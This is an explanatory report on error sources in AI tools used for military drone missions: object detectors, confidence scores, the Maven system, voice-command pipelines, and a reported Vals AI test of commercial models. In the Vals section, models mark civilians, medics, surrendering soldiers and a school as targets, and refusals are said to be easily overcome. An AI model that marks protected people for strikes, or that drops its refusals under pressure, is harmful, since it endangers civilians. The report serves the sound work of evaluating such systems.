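# AI errors in military drone operations and the reliability of language-model tools

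## How a drone mission runs and where AI models enter it

An unmanned aircraft system, or drone, is an aircraft without a pilot on board, together with the control station, data link and crew that operate it. Armed forces use drones to watch an area and to find and attack targets, and over the past decade they have added AI models to more and more of that work. Some models detect vehicles in video, while others turn an order into a route or condense large amounts of intelligence into one page for a commander. All of them make mistakes, but missed trucks, invented sentences and misunderstood orders have different causes, and different people can notice them.

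For that reason, the word "AI" is often too broad to be useful. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military systems by whether they support decisions, steer a weapon over the last stretch to its target, run a whole engagement alone, or coordinate swarms. They argue that a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another.

### The aircraft, the crew and the steps of a mission

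The aircraft carries a payload, usually a camera for visible light or heat, and sometimes a weapon. The control station can be a room full of screens or a tablet in a trench. A data link carries commands up to the aircraft and video back down. Most small drones use a radio link, which an enemy can jam. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine avoid this by trailing a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. An operator is anyone who directs the aircraft or its sensors, or who reviews what an AI tool proposes. On a small attack drone, one person may do all of this. A large surveillance aircraft has a pilot, a sensor operator and analysts who may sit on another continent.

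A mission starts with tasking, in which a commander orders, for example, a watch on a road junction until dusk. Planning turns the order into a route with heights, timings and fuel needs, and identifies the airspace the aircraft must avoid. The aircraft then flies the route and begins the search, in which its sensors sweep the area and a person or a model flags objects of interest.

Identification means working out what a flagged object is, for example that it is a vehicle, then that it is a truck, and then that it belongs to an enemy army. Before an attack, the crew needs positive identification, the required degree of certainty that an object is a lawful military target. A commander then decides whether to strike, keep watching or leave. The crew carries out the strike or sends a report. Finally, in the assessment stage, analysts compare images from before and after the strike to judge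 what it hit and whether it worked. Their judgement shapes the next tasking, so a mistake in assessment can become the basis for another mission.

### Three kinds of model

An object detector is a small image model trained to find a fixed list of object types. For each video frame, it returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. It can only use labels from its list, so if the list holds "tank", "truck" and "person", it will either give a combine harvester no box or label it as one of those three. Detectors run on aircraft and on servers that process stored drone video and satellite pictures.

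A language model takes input such as an order, a stack of reports or a database extract, and produces text, plans or code by predicting what comes next. A vision-language model also accepts images, so an analyst can ask it open questions, such as whether a bridge still looks passable. It is not limited to a fixed list of objects, but it normally answers in a sentence without a confidence score. Both kinds of model run mainly in data centres and on command-post servers.

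One product can contain all of these. The Maven Smart System, the US military's Palantir-built platform, combines intelligence sources and proposes targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists "computer-vision detections" and "generative AI" as separate functions of the platform. An error "by Maven" could therefore be a wrong box on a photograph or a wrong sentence in a summary, and the two would need different remedies. For several years, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the image models while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office managed the text functions. A March 2026 memo ordered that oversight of the whole platform move to the Pentagon office.

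### Terms for errors and for human control

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of its alerts that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Suppose 100 trucks stand in an area and a detector raises 120 alerts, 80 of them on real trucks. Its precision is 80/120, or 67 per cent, and its recall is 80/100, or 80 per cent. If the operator sets a higher threshold, so that only alerts with a higher confidence score appear on the screen, there might be 70 alerts, 63 of them right. Precision would then rise to 90 per cent and recall would drop to 63 per cent.

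The right balance between false alarms and misses depends on the stage of the mission. During a search, an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but a miss may cause the mission to fail. Just before a strike, a false alarm can lead to someone's death. Analysts also can't rely on the confidence score alone, because a score of 0.9 means that nine alerts in ten are right only if someone has checked the scores against results on similar images.

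Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, such as snow where the training pictures showed sand, a new camera, smoke, or a vehicle under netting. Precision and recall measured before the shift may no longer hold after it, yet the confidence scores on the screen can stay just as high.

Language models have their own type of error, called a hallucination, which is a fluent statement that the model's sources do not support. If a flight log records two men by a wall and the summary describes two armed men, the added word "armed" reads as smoothly as the rest.

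A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until that person approves, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Neither term describes how well the person checks the system, and people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence should raise doubt, which researchers call automation bias. Some weapons fit neither term for the whole flight, because an operator may choose the target, then lose the radio link and have no way to call the drone back.

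### Why large language models mostly stay on the ground

A small drone has to carry its computer and the battery that powers it, so the weight and power used for AI reduce its range or payload. Even for detectors, Steckler estimates that the best models that fit on such hardware perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Reasoning models, he writes, take far too long to reach a decision for use in battle, and systems that combine images with language remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations.

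The delay comes from the language model's size and the way it writes its answer. A detector for small aircraft has a few million to some tens of millions of parameters, the numbers fixed in training, and can process dozens of frames a second. Even a modest language model has billions, and it reads through practically all of them for each fragment of a word it writes. On a small onboard computer whose memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, a model with 8 billion parameters at one byte each can produce at most about 12 fragments a second. A 60-fragment answer therefore takes about five seconds, in which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 100 metres. The largest models would not fit in the computer's memory.

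The model could instead run on the ground and receive images from the drone, but only while the link works. Jamming is the main reason to want more autonomy on board, and a jammed drone cannot reach a server. Steckler adds that some units in Ukraine lower the resolution of the images they transmit to avoid detection, which would give a model on the ground less detail to work with.

Language models mostly handle orders and plans before take-off and reports after the images have reached a command post, while the aircraft carries detectors, trackers and navigation software. Language models could take on more work aboard the aircraft as onboard processors improve. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (Han, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on assigning and routing fleets of mostly civilian drones, still lists delay and onboard deployment among the open problems. It places the language model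 between human instructions and the conventional software that calculates routes. In that design, the model interprets the order, and separate software called a validator checks the plan against fixed rules before anything acts on it.

### What armed forces use now

The best-documented military use of language models close to drone work is in Maven, a project that began in 2017 and relied on image models for most of its history. Steckler cites an estimate from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a language model from Anthropic, raised it to 5,000. That averages one target every 17 seconds over 24 hours, though many people share the work. The estimate does not measure accuracy.

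Most of what is known about the language models' role there comes from unnamed people who spoke to the BBC. In their account, which TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* relays, analysts went through satellite photographs and drone footage in Maven, and the data then passed to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. A language model that receives only a detector's labels inherits the detector's errors and has no image to check them against.

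The models inside Maven have since changed. In February 2026 the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's tools after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using them, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. People familiar with the matter said staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on American television that the replacements were models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and openly downloadable ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He also objected to a Bloomberg report that staff had relied too heavily on Maven before a US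 strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. Sankar said the switch had not disturbed operations, but anything analysts had learned about Claude's typical errors may not apply to the new models.

An agreement of 1 October 2026 opened Maven to every command in the US Marine Corps, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Previously, only selected commands had access, and only on a secret network. Officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. The Marines have also replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so the tool is now used to report on missions too.

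Ordinary chatbots reach far more people but are less directly involved in flying drones. The Pentagon unveiled its portal, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the two new chatbots are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Secret target files should never enter the portal. More than 1.7 million people had used it by the end of August 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*, and the department intends ChatGPT to be used for planning, policy, logistics and administration. A wrong figure in a supply plan could still reach a drone unit.

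Voice command is at an earlier stage. On 10 September 2024 the weapons company Anduril showed reporters in Texas one engineer controlling four small jet drones by voice and keyboard. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes how the engineer spoke a short code phrase, "Mustang, fence in", and the formation began its patrol. When a simulated enemy aircraft approached, a synthetic voice asked permission to intercept it and later to engage it, and the engineer approved both requests. Planners had drawn the patrol boundary before the flight, chosen from ready-made manoeuvres and required the requests for permission, so the spoken words mostly triggered behaviour people had already set up.

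The magazine's reporter mentions only software that converts speech to text and text to speech, and Axios' *In remote Texas, Anduril probes future of drone warfare* (2024) does not identify the type of model, although some retellings say a language model relayed orders to the drones. Axios also notes that the test took place without electronic interference or the general chaos of war. The demonstration is some evidence that an operator can control a small formation by voice in clear skies, but it offers little evidence of how a language model handles a freely worded order.

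The Pentagon now wants software that accepts freely worded orders. On 13 January 2026 it opened a contest worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", which turns a commander's voice, text or touch input into instructions for a mixed fleet. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan asks for a way to express effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language instead of through menus. The plan had five phases over six months, and the later ones extend to finding and engaging targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

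The people involved disagree about how much of this a language model should do. Several defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translating commands. OpenAI's reported role fits that limit. People familiar with it told Bloomberg that the company's openly available model would convert spoken commands into digital instructions, but would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or choose targets. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) describes a diagram from one bid that places OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machines, so every order passes through it even though its role is narrow. SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, were reportedly working on the entire project. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google had a successful submission but withdrew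 on 11 February after an internal ethics review.

Ten months after the launch, the contest was still running. The department said on 19 November that it would publish results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Evaluators run live tests of the entries and assess whether each one reduces the operator's workload, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports. The contest has not yet produced a public figure for how often the software gets an order wrong.

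Some companies use one program throughout a mission. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes an orchestrator in Fury, software from the start-up Scout AI. Under human supervision, the orchestrator tasks ground and air vehicles in natural language, adjusts the plan as the situation changes and finishes with a damage assessment. If the same software identifies the target and assesses the damage, it can carry a mistaken identification into the assessment.

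The AI that armies buy in bulk for the aircraft themselves is narrower. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from the Californian company Neros. Its winning model offers terminal guidance, which automatically steers the drone towards a target the operator has selected in the last part of a flight, often after the radio link is lost. Steckler notes that in Ukraine the company The Fourth Law sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone. He found no unmanned system there that works without at least one human pilot.

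### Where an error can enter and who could stop it

The table follows the mission in order. Its last column lists the next safeguard in a well-run unit, though a crew under fire may skip it.

| Mission step | What the model receives | What it returns | Typical error | Next person or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasking | A spoken or written order | A structured task with place, time and limits | A misheard place name; a lost condition such as "stay west of the river" | The operator, who compares the task with the order |
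| Planning | The task, maps, airspace rules, aircraft data | Routes, assignments and timings | A route beyond the battery's range or through closed airspace | A validator, then the mission planner |
| Flight | Camera images, motion-sensor data, a stored map | An estimate of position and steering corrections | A false match with the map in fog, in snow or over changed ground | The pilot, while the link holds |
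| Search | Video frames or satellite pictures | Boxes, labels and confidence scores | A false alarm or a missed object | The sensor operator or image analyst for a false alarm; for a miss, only someone who also watches the raw video |
| Identification | Flagged images, detector labels, other reports | An object type or a proposed target | A civilian vehicle with a military label; a description the image does not support | An analyst with a second, independent source |
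| Decision | Target files and intelligence reports | A summary, a ranking or a set of options | A hallucination, an outdated fact or an omitted doubt | The commander and the legal adviser |
| Strike | Live images and the operator's selected target | Steering commands | A switch from the selected object to a similar one nearby | The operator, while the link holds; after that, nobody |
| Report | Notes, flight logs and images | A draft report | A statement with no basis in the sources | The analyst who signs the report |
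| Assessment | Images from before and after the strike | An estimate of the damage | An intact vehicle counted as destroyed, or a decoy counted as real | A second analyst, preferably with a different sensor |

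## Misread images: objects, people and buildings

During search and identification, the camera produces more pictures than a crew can examine closely, so an object detector largely determines which ones a person looks at. The detector can miss a military vehicle or label a tractor a tank. How often each error happens depends on the model, a setting the unit chooses, the weather, and how many military vehicles are in the area.

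### From a frame to an alert

A detector works on one frame (a single video image or satellite photograph) at a time. The objects it has to find are usually tiny. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), estimates that an object of interest fills about 0.02 per cent of a picture taken from space. By comparison, a traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the view at an automated passport gate. In a high-definition video frame of about 2 million pixels, 0.02 per cent would be roughly 400 pixels, or a square 20 pixels wide.

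Many detectors accept only pictures of a fixed size, for example 640 by 640 pixels. If the software shrinks a frame 1,920 pixels wide to fit, a 20-pixel vehicle becomes about 7 pixels wide, and at that size a tank and a bus look much alike. The software can instead cut the frame into tiles and run the detector on each one. This keeps the detail but takes more computing time, and a vehicle on the border between two tiles may be unrecognisable in both unless the tiles overlap.

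The detector then proposes many boxes that might contain something. For each box, it calculates a confidence score for every class label on its list, such as "tank" or "truck", and keeps the label with the highest score. It usually proposes several boxes for the same object, so the software keeps only one of any group that overlaps heavily, which can cause two trucks parked side by side to be counted as one. Finally, the software discards every box whose score falls below the threshold and reports the rest as alerts.

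According to CSIS, Maven marks possible targets in live video with yellow boxes, and users can check the labels. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes a US Army exercise in North Carolina in 2020. A program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

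A correct label falls far short of positive identification. "Truck" correctly describes both an army lorry and a baker's van of the same size, and "person" describes a soldier, a medic or a prisoner. Whitworth said he always looks for several overlapping sources before trusting an identification.

### Thresholds and rare objects

Suppose a detector searches an area that contains 10,000 objects, including cars, tractors, sheds and shipping containers. Only 100 are military vehicles. The detector has a recall of 90 per cent, so it flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10. Its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, so it also wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900 objects. The analyst receives 585 alerts, of which 90, or about 15 per cent, are right.

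A detector with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate sounds much better than that. The result is so poor because there are 99 other objects for every military vehicle, and a small share of a very large group can easily outnumber a large share of a small one. If *b* stands for the base rate, the share of all objects that really are military vehicles, then:

precision = (recall × *b*) ÷ (recall × *b* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *b*))

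With a base rate of 1 per cent, the detector's precision is 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or 15 per cent. If the same detector searched an assembly area where half the objects were military vehicles, 95 per cent of its alerts would be right. Precision measured on a test range full of tanks is therefore a poor guide to precision in a search over farmland.

The unit can move the threshold, but this raises or lowers both recall and the false-alarm rate. The middle row of the table is the example above, and the other two rows use invented rates to show the direction of the change.

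| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Vehicles found | Vehicles missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 15% | 98 | 2 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 60 | 40 | about 50 | 55% |

At the high threshold, slightly more than half of the alerts are correct, but the detector misses 40 vehicles. To find 90 vehicles with nine in ten alerts correct, it could raise only 10 false alerts among 9,900 objects, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. This detector cannot achieve that at any threshold, so the unit would need a better model or a second source of information, such as radar.

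Alerts can be useful in a search even if only 15 per cent of them are correct. At ten seconds each, an analyst would need almost 28 hours to check all 10,000 objects, but only a little over an hour and a half to check the 585 alerts. If the alerts went straight into a list of targets without this check, the list would contain more than five wrong entries for every right one.

Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that NGA's Whitworth said Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. If nobody removes false alerts before this intelligence reaches a commander, its precision is the model's precision, and the commander would need to know the base rate to judge it.

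With video, the software can avoid some errors by requiring an object to appear in several consecutive frames before raising an alert. This removes brief errors caused by a shadow or a blurred frame. It helps much less when a tractor resembles a tank, because the tractor will usually look the same in the next thirty frames.

A single accuracy figure can hide the whole problem. In the example, the detector finds 90 vehicles and correctly ignores 9,405 other objects, so it handles 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, an accuracy of 95 per cent. A program that never raised an alert would reach 99 per cent without finding any vehicles.

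### Snow, steep angles and unfamiliar vehicles

A detector is vulnerable to distribution shift because it learns whatever visual patterns separate the labels in its training examples. These may include the shape of a turret, the length of a shadow or the colour of the ground. Snow can hide a vehicle's outline, and netting breaks it up. A view from directly above hides the wheels and the sides of the hull.

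Maven's training pictures emphasised deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, reports that the algorithms struggled in Ukraine with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. It adds that training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and that the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine in 2021–22.

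A vehicle's condition can matter as much as its type, as with the tank without a turret. The crew may lose nothing if the detector misses it, because the tank is already out of action, but may waste a weapon on a wreck if the detector correctly labels it "tank". According to Steckler, telling a destroyed vehicle from a working one is one of the judgements that need more sophisticated models than the detectors now common on drones.

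Camouflage lowers recall most directly. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, says that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. He adds that the method works in large offensives against targets in the open (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). His estimate comes from experience at the front and no published test supports it, but it is consistent with how a detector trained on visible outlines would be expected to perform.

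New vehicle types cause the same problem more slowly. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, explains the difficulty in *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026). An intelligence analyst often needs to know only that an object is a tank or a truck, but an attack may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, two Russian-made types that look similar from the air. Labelled pictures that show such differences are hard to obtain, and they go out of date as an enemy modifies its equipment. Secrecy rules often keep the newest pictures from the developers who need them for retraining. Pierson also criticises approval procedures that freeze a model once officials accept it, because the vehicles it must recognise continue to change.

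Frequent retraining would help, but correcting one weakness of a model can create another, which Steckler calls a "seesaw effect". His example is self-driving cars that learned from crash data to swerve so hard that they caused more crashes. A detector retrained on images of snow might likewise become worse in the desert, and a unit would notice only if someone repeated the old tests after the update. The armed forces also lack well-organised images for retraining. Steckler quotes the manager of an Army AI programme, who said in 2024 that the Army's data was scattered and unlabelled.

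### Wrong answers with high confidence

Confidence scores often don't fall when distribution shift lowers accuracy, which makes the shift harder for operators to cope with. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports a case described that December by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official. Developers first gave an experimental target recogniser slanted views from a sensor used to search for one surface-to-surface missile. They then switched to another sensor, used to search for several missiles from almost directly above.

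Simpson said the recogniser was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90 per cent. He blamed the training data and considered the false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. His account is the main public evidence of this failure in a US military system, but it is weak evidence because it is one official's spoken summary and doesn't give the number of pictures or define a correct answer. Livingstone later wrote that the 25 per cent came from "real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test of an experimental program.

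This can happen because of how detectors calculate confidence. In a common design, the network computes a raw number for each label, and a fixed formula converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A raw number of 0 becomes 0.5, and 2.2 becomes 0.9. During training, the network learns to produce large raw numbers for pictures that show the labelled object. The formula doesn't account for how much a new picture differs from the training pictures, so an unfamiliar object that shares a few strong features with a missile can receive a confidence of 0.9.

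Engineers can calibrate the scores by adjusting the formula until alerts that score near 0.9 are right about 90 per cent of the time. But the calibration is based on a particular set of pictures, and a new sensor or season can undo it. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem either, because a threshold of 0.8 still lets through every wrong alert that scores 0.9, and one of 0.95 may also remove many right ones.

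An analyst who sees a confidence score of "0.9" therefore needs to know which pictures engineers used to check that score, and when they did so. Pierson writes that there is little doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty in operations. She adds that analysts often respond by going through the pictures by hand, which she considers reasonable because they are personally responsible for their judgements.

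### What is known about Maven's accuracy

The accuracy figure most often quoted for Maven, about 60 per cent, comes from a Bloomberg report by Katrina Manson in February 2024, which compared the system with human analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. The analysts could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's rate was closer to 60 per cent, and around 30 per cent in snow. Livingstone's article of March 2026 repeats the comparison for "objects" in general and gives Maven a rate below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility.

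If the figures measure recall, the analysts would recognise 84 out of 100 tanks and Maven 60. The figures do not account for false alarms. If Maven had found 60 of the 100 military vehicles in the earlier example, 38 per cent of its alerts would have been right with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 11 per cent with a rate of 5 per cent. The published comparison also omits how many pictures were used and how long the analysts had for each, which matters because the main reason to use a detector is to save time.

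The 60 per cent figure is almost three years old. NGA has since had time to train new models and collect new pictures, so Maven may well do better today, though how much better is not public. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's description of its work, sets the aim of improving its models until they "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking, but gives no results.

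Two inspectors general issued the latest official evaluation of Maven in February 2026. The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) contains a public summary, which credits the agency with "significant progress" in integrating Maven and bringing it to military users but criticises the lack of a formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's AI capabilities. The summary gives no recall, precision or error rate. The full evaluation contains classified information, and the DoD Office of Inspector General offers no redacted version. In June 2026 that office opened a follow-up, the Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), to check whether agencies had acted on its recommendations, including those on Maven.

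The figures officials do publish are about speed. In the Cipher Brief interview, Whitworth called processing speed the best measure of how good the agency's year was, and reported that delays had fallen by 80 per cent in one year. A faster detector helps a crew tracking a moving vehicle, but it also delivers false alerts sooner. The war with Iran could have produced newer evidence on accuracy, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed there, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

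People who have worked with the technology disagree about what to conclude. Pierson considers computer vision mature and blames institutions for using it too little. She wants detectors to make the first pass over all imagery by default so that people can concentrate on interpretation. She compares this to hospitals where software marks possible tumours and a doctor makes the diagnosis. She says some models outperform people at detection but gives no measurements for military imagery. Her warnings about scarce labels and models becoming outdated suggest that a detector could be good enough to direct an analyst's attention well before it is good enough to identify a target.

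Shabibi (2026) is more sceptical, and in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* finds no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of the investigation published by the monitoring group Airwars, bases this finding on early US experiments with military AI in Somalia. The finding counts against claims that AI had already made strikes more precise, but it cannot isolate the effect of the image models, because the number of civilian deaths also depends on how many strikes commanders order and which rules they follow.

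### The Vals AI test of general-purpose models

All the figures so far concern detectors built for military imagery. Vision-language models raise a different problem, because a model sold for office work can be used to interpret battlefield images. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) dates the use of machine vision in US targeting to 2021 and describes language models as a later addition, which the Pentagon has adopted much faster than anyone can test for targeting.

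On 17 November 2026 Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, an experiment on what commercial models do with such pictures. For the first part, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov built a three-dimensional computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers and armoured vehicles as well as villagers, journalists, medics and ambulances. They placed almost 200 camera views in it, imitating three kinds of drone. They then used an image model to make the scenes look more realistic and added some real drone footage from the war, as Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports.

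Researchers asked 14 models to mark military targets. Under plain requests, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro marked at least one target in 79 per cent of its responses, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 73 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71 per cent, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 36 per cent. Albeu reports rates of 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 6 per cent for its GPT-6 Astra.

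The models marked some people and vehicles that the laws of war protect. Opus 5.5 marked 14 civilians in one scene, NDTV reports, and it also put boxes around medics and ambulances. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering.

These results do not show why a model put a box around an ambulance. It may have mistaken the ambulance for a military vehicle, or recognised it and marked it anyway because the request was for targets. The first error calls for better image recognition, and the second for training on which objects the model must leave out. A follow-up test could distinguish the two by having the model name each object before it selects any.

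In the second part of the experiment, models reported whether people were visible in drone pictures. Simulated strikes followed the positive reports, and the models then saw pictures of the results. Most kept reporting people. A model could read every picture correctly and still contribute to an unlawful strike, because it reported only whether someone was there. In one run, Opus 5.5 helped locate four adults, who were civilians or surrendering soldiers, and two small children. It later objected that its answers seemed to serve as the confirmation step before strikes, and it declined to continue.

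The third part used real satellite pictures of Minab in southern Iran, including the school that a US missile hit on 28 February 2026. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* explains that the pictures dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed a wall between the school and a neighbouring military compound. Vals counted the school as marked if a model's box covered the building or a point lay within its outline. Each model had 32 trials. Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of them, while OpenAI's models never did, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, which carries Bloomberg's report.

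The numbers are approximate because there were only 32 trials. If the trials were independent, 22 marks would be compatible with an underlying rate between about 51 and 82 per cent, and zero marks with a rate of up to about 9 per cent. The difference between the models is therefore real for these pictures. But all the trials concern one school next to one compound, so they cannot show how often either company's models would mark schools elsewhere.

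OpenAI's models never marked the school under plain requests, but this does not prove that they recognised it. The result may owe more to refusals than to a better reading of the picture, since a model that refuses to answer marks neither schools nor tanks. The refusals were easily overcome in the experiment, and three OpenAI models then marked the school in 9, 11 and 13 of 32 trials.

The percentages for the drone scenes do not measure accuracy, because a response counts if it contains at least one mark, whether on a tank or an ambulance. They give neither the share of marks that were right nor the share of real targets that the model found. A cautious model with poor vision would look better on this measure than a compliant one that identified every object correctly. Vals says it did not set out to test the models' accuracy in choosing targets, their adherence to the laws of war or their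 performance within the US military's own procedures. The researchers used commercial models and had no access to the versions adapted for government, and the experiment included no legal checks or human reviewers.

A model's willingness to mark images can also change quickly between versions. On the satellite pictures, the share of responses with at least one mark rose from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 92 per cent for Opus 5.5, according to NDTV. The rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent over the same period. The researchers link the change in Claude to the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes how the model should behave, but many other things also change between versions. An organisation that tested one version would have to repeat the test after each update.

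Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said the examples were "very clearly" against its rules. It was already working on further safeguards, and its spokesperson said today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The company also pointed out that the test assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in a real military operation. OpenAI said it prohibits the uses Vals simulated and is developing more protection against misuse involving drones. Google said it did not design its models for these purposes. A Pentagon official said the department does not comment on external reports but remains committed to rigorous verification of intelligence.

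Vals acknowledges that delay and limited onboard computing make these models hard to use for live targeting on drones. It sees a more immediate risk that people will use them to label large amounts of combat video as training data, according to UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets*. A detector trained on those labels would learn any mistakes in them. If the labels marked ambulances as targets, a small, fast model could repeat the error with a high confidence score, and a test scored against the same labels would count the error as correct.

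## From a spoken order to a flight plan

Some errors occur before the camera records anything, while software is turning a spoken order into a flight plan. Suppose an operator says, "Drone two, survey the north bank at 60 metres and keep clear of the hospital." Speech recognition converts the sound to text, and a language model converts the text into a structured plan with separate fields for the drone, task, place and height. Planning software then works out the route, and other software translates the route into commands for the autopilot, the onboard program that keeps the aircraft stable and flies it from point to point.

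Han and colleagues describe this as a pipeline, in which each stage works from the output of the one before. If the second stage picks the wrong building, the drone will fly there even if every later stage works perfectly.

### Misheard words

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, tested the steps that turn speech into a structured command. They generated spoken commands using synthetic voices in 11 accents, transcribed them with OpenAI's Whisper and gave the text to a small language model. The model had to choose one of 13 permitted actions and one of nine addressees, such as "drone two" or "team red".

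With clean audio, the model got both right for only 51 per cent of commands. Most errors were in the addressee, because Whisper often wrote "drone too" for "drone two" or "read" for "red". When the researchers told the model to expect words that sound alike, the share rose to 70 per cent with clean audio and from 42 to 63 per cent with background noise. The same instruction cut the rate of wrongly executed critical commands, such as an unintended landing, from 0.32 to 0.07 with clean audio and from 0.41 to 0.15 with noise, but the researchers' goal was zero.

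A trained operator with a good headset would probably do better. Some of the synthetic recordings were hard even for people to understand, and the researchers deliberately left the drone's name out of about 15 per cent of the commands. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) notes that most drone speech systems based on language models have been tested only in controlled or simulated settings, so there is little field data for comparison.

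Correct words can also lead to the wrong action. In Ameri and colleagues' system, "abort" makes the drone return or land, while "suspend" makes it hover where it is. The model had trouble telling them apart, and an operator who shouts "stop what you are doing" could mean either. *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users* (2026) compared transcription accuracy with command recognition for untrained users. Whisper's word error rate was 6.64 per cent, yet the system that worked from its transcripts identified the intended command only 79 per cent of the time. A model that classified the sound directly reached 93 per cent, but it recognised only the direction of a movement, not the distance.

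### The wrong place and the missing restriction

Even with a perfect transcript, software has to connect "the north bank" and "the hospital" to points on a map. In *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (Yuan, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the language model only identifies what kinds of place the order mentions and which limits apply. A map service finds the places, and conventional algorithms choose a route that avoids restricted airspace. The pilot can change the result after each stage.

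Because the coordinates come from a map service, the model is less likely to invent them. But the service can return the wrong place. There may be two hospitals near the river, or the map may still show one that closed last year. A search for "north bank" could return a branch of a bank.

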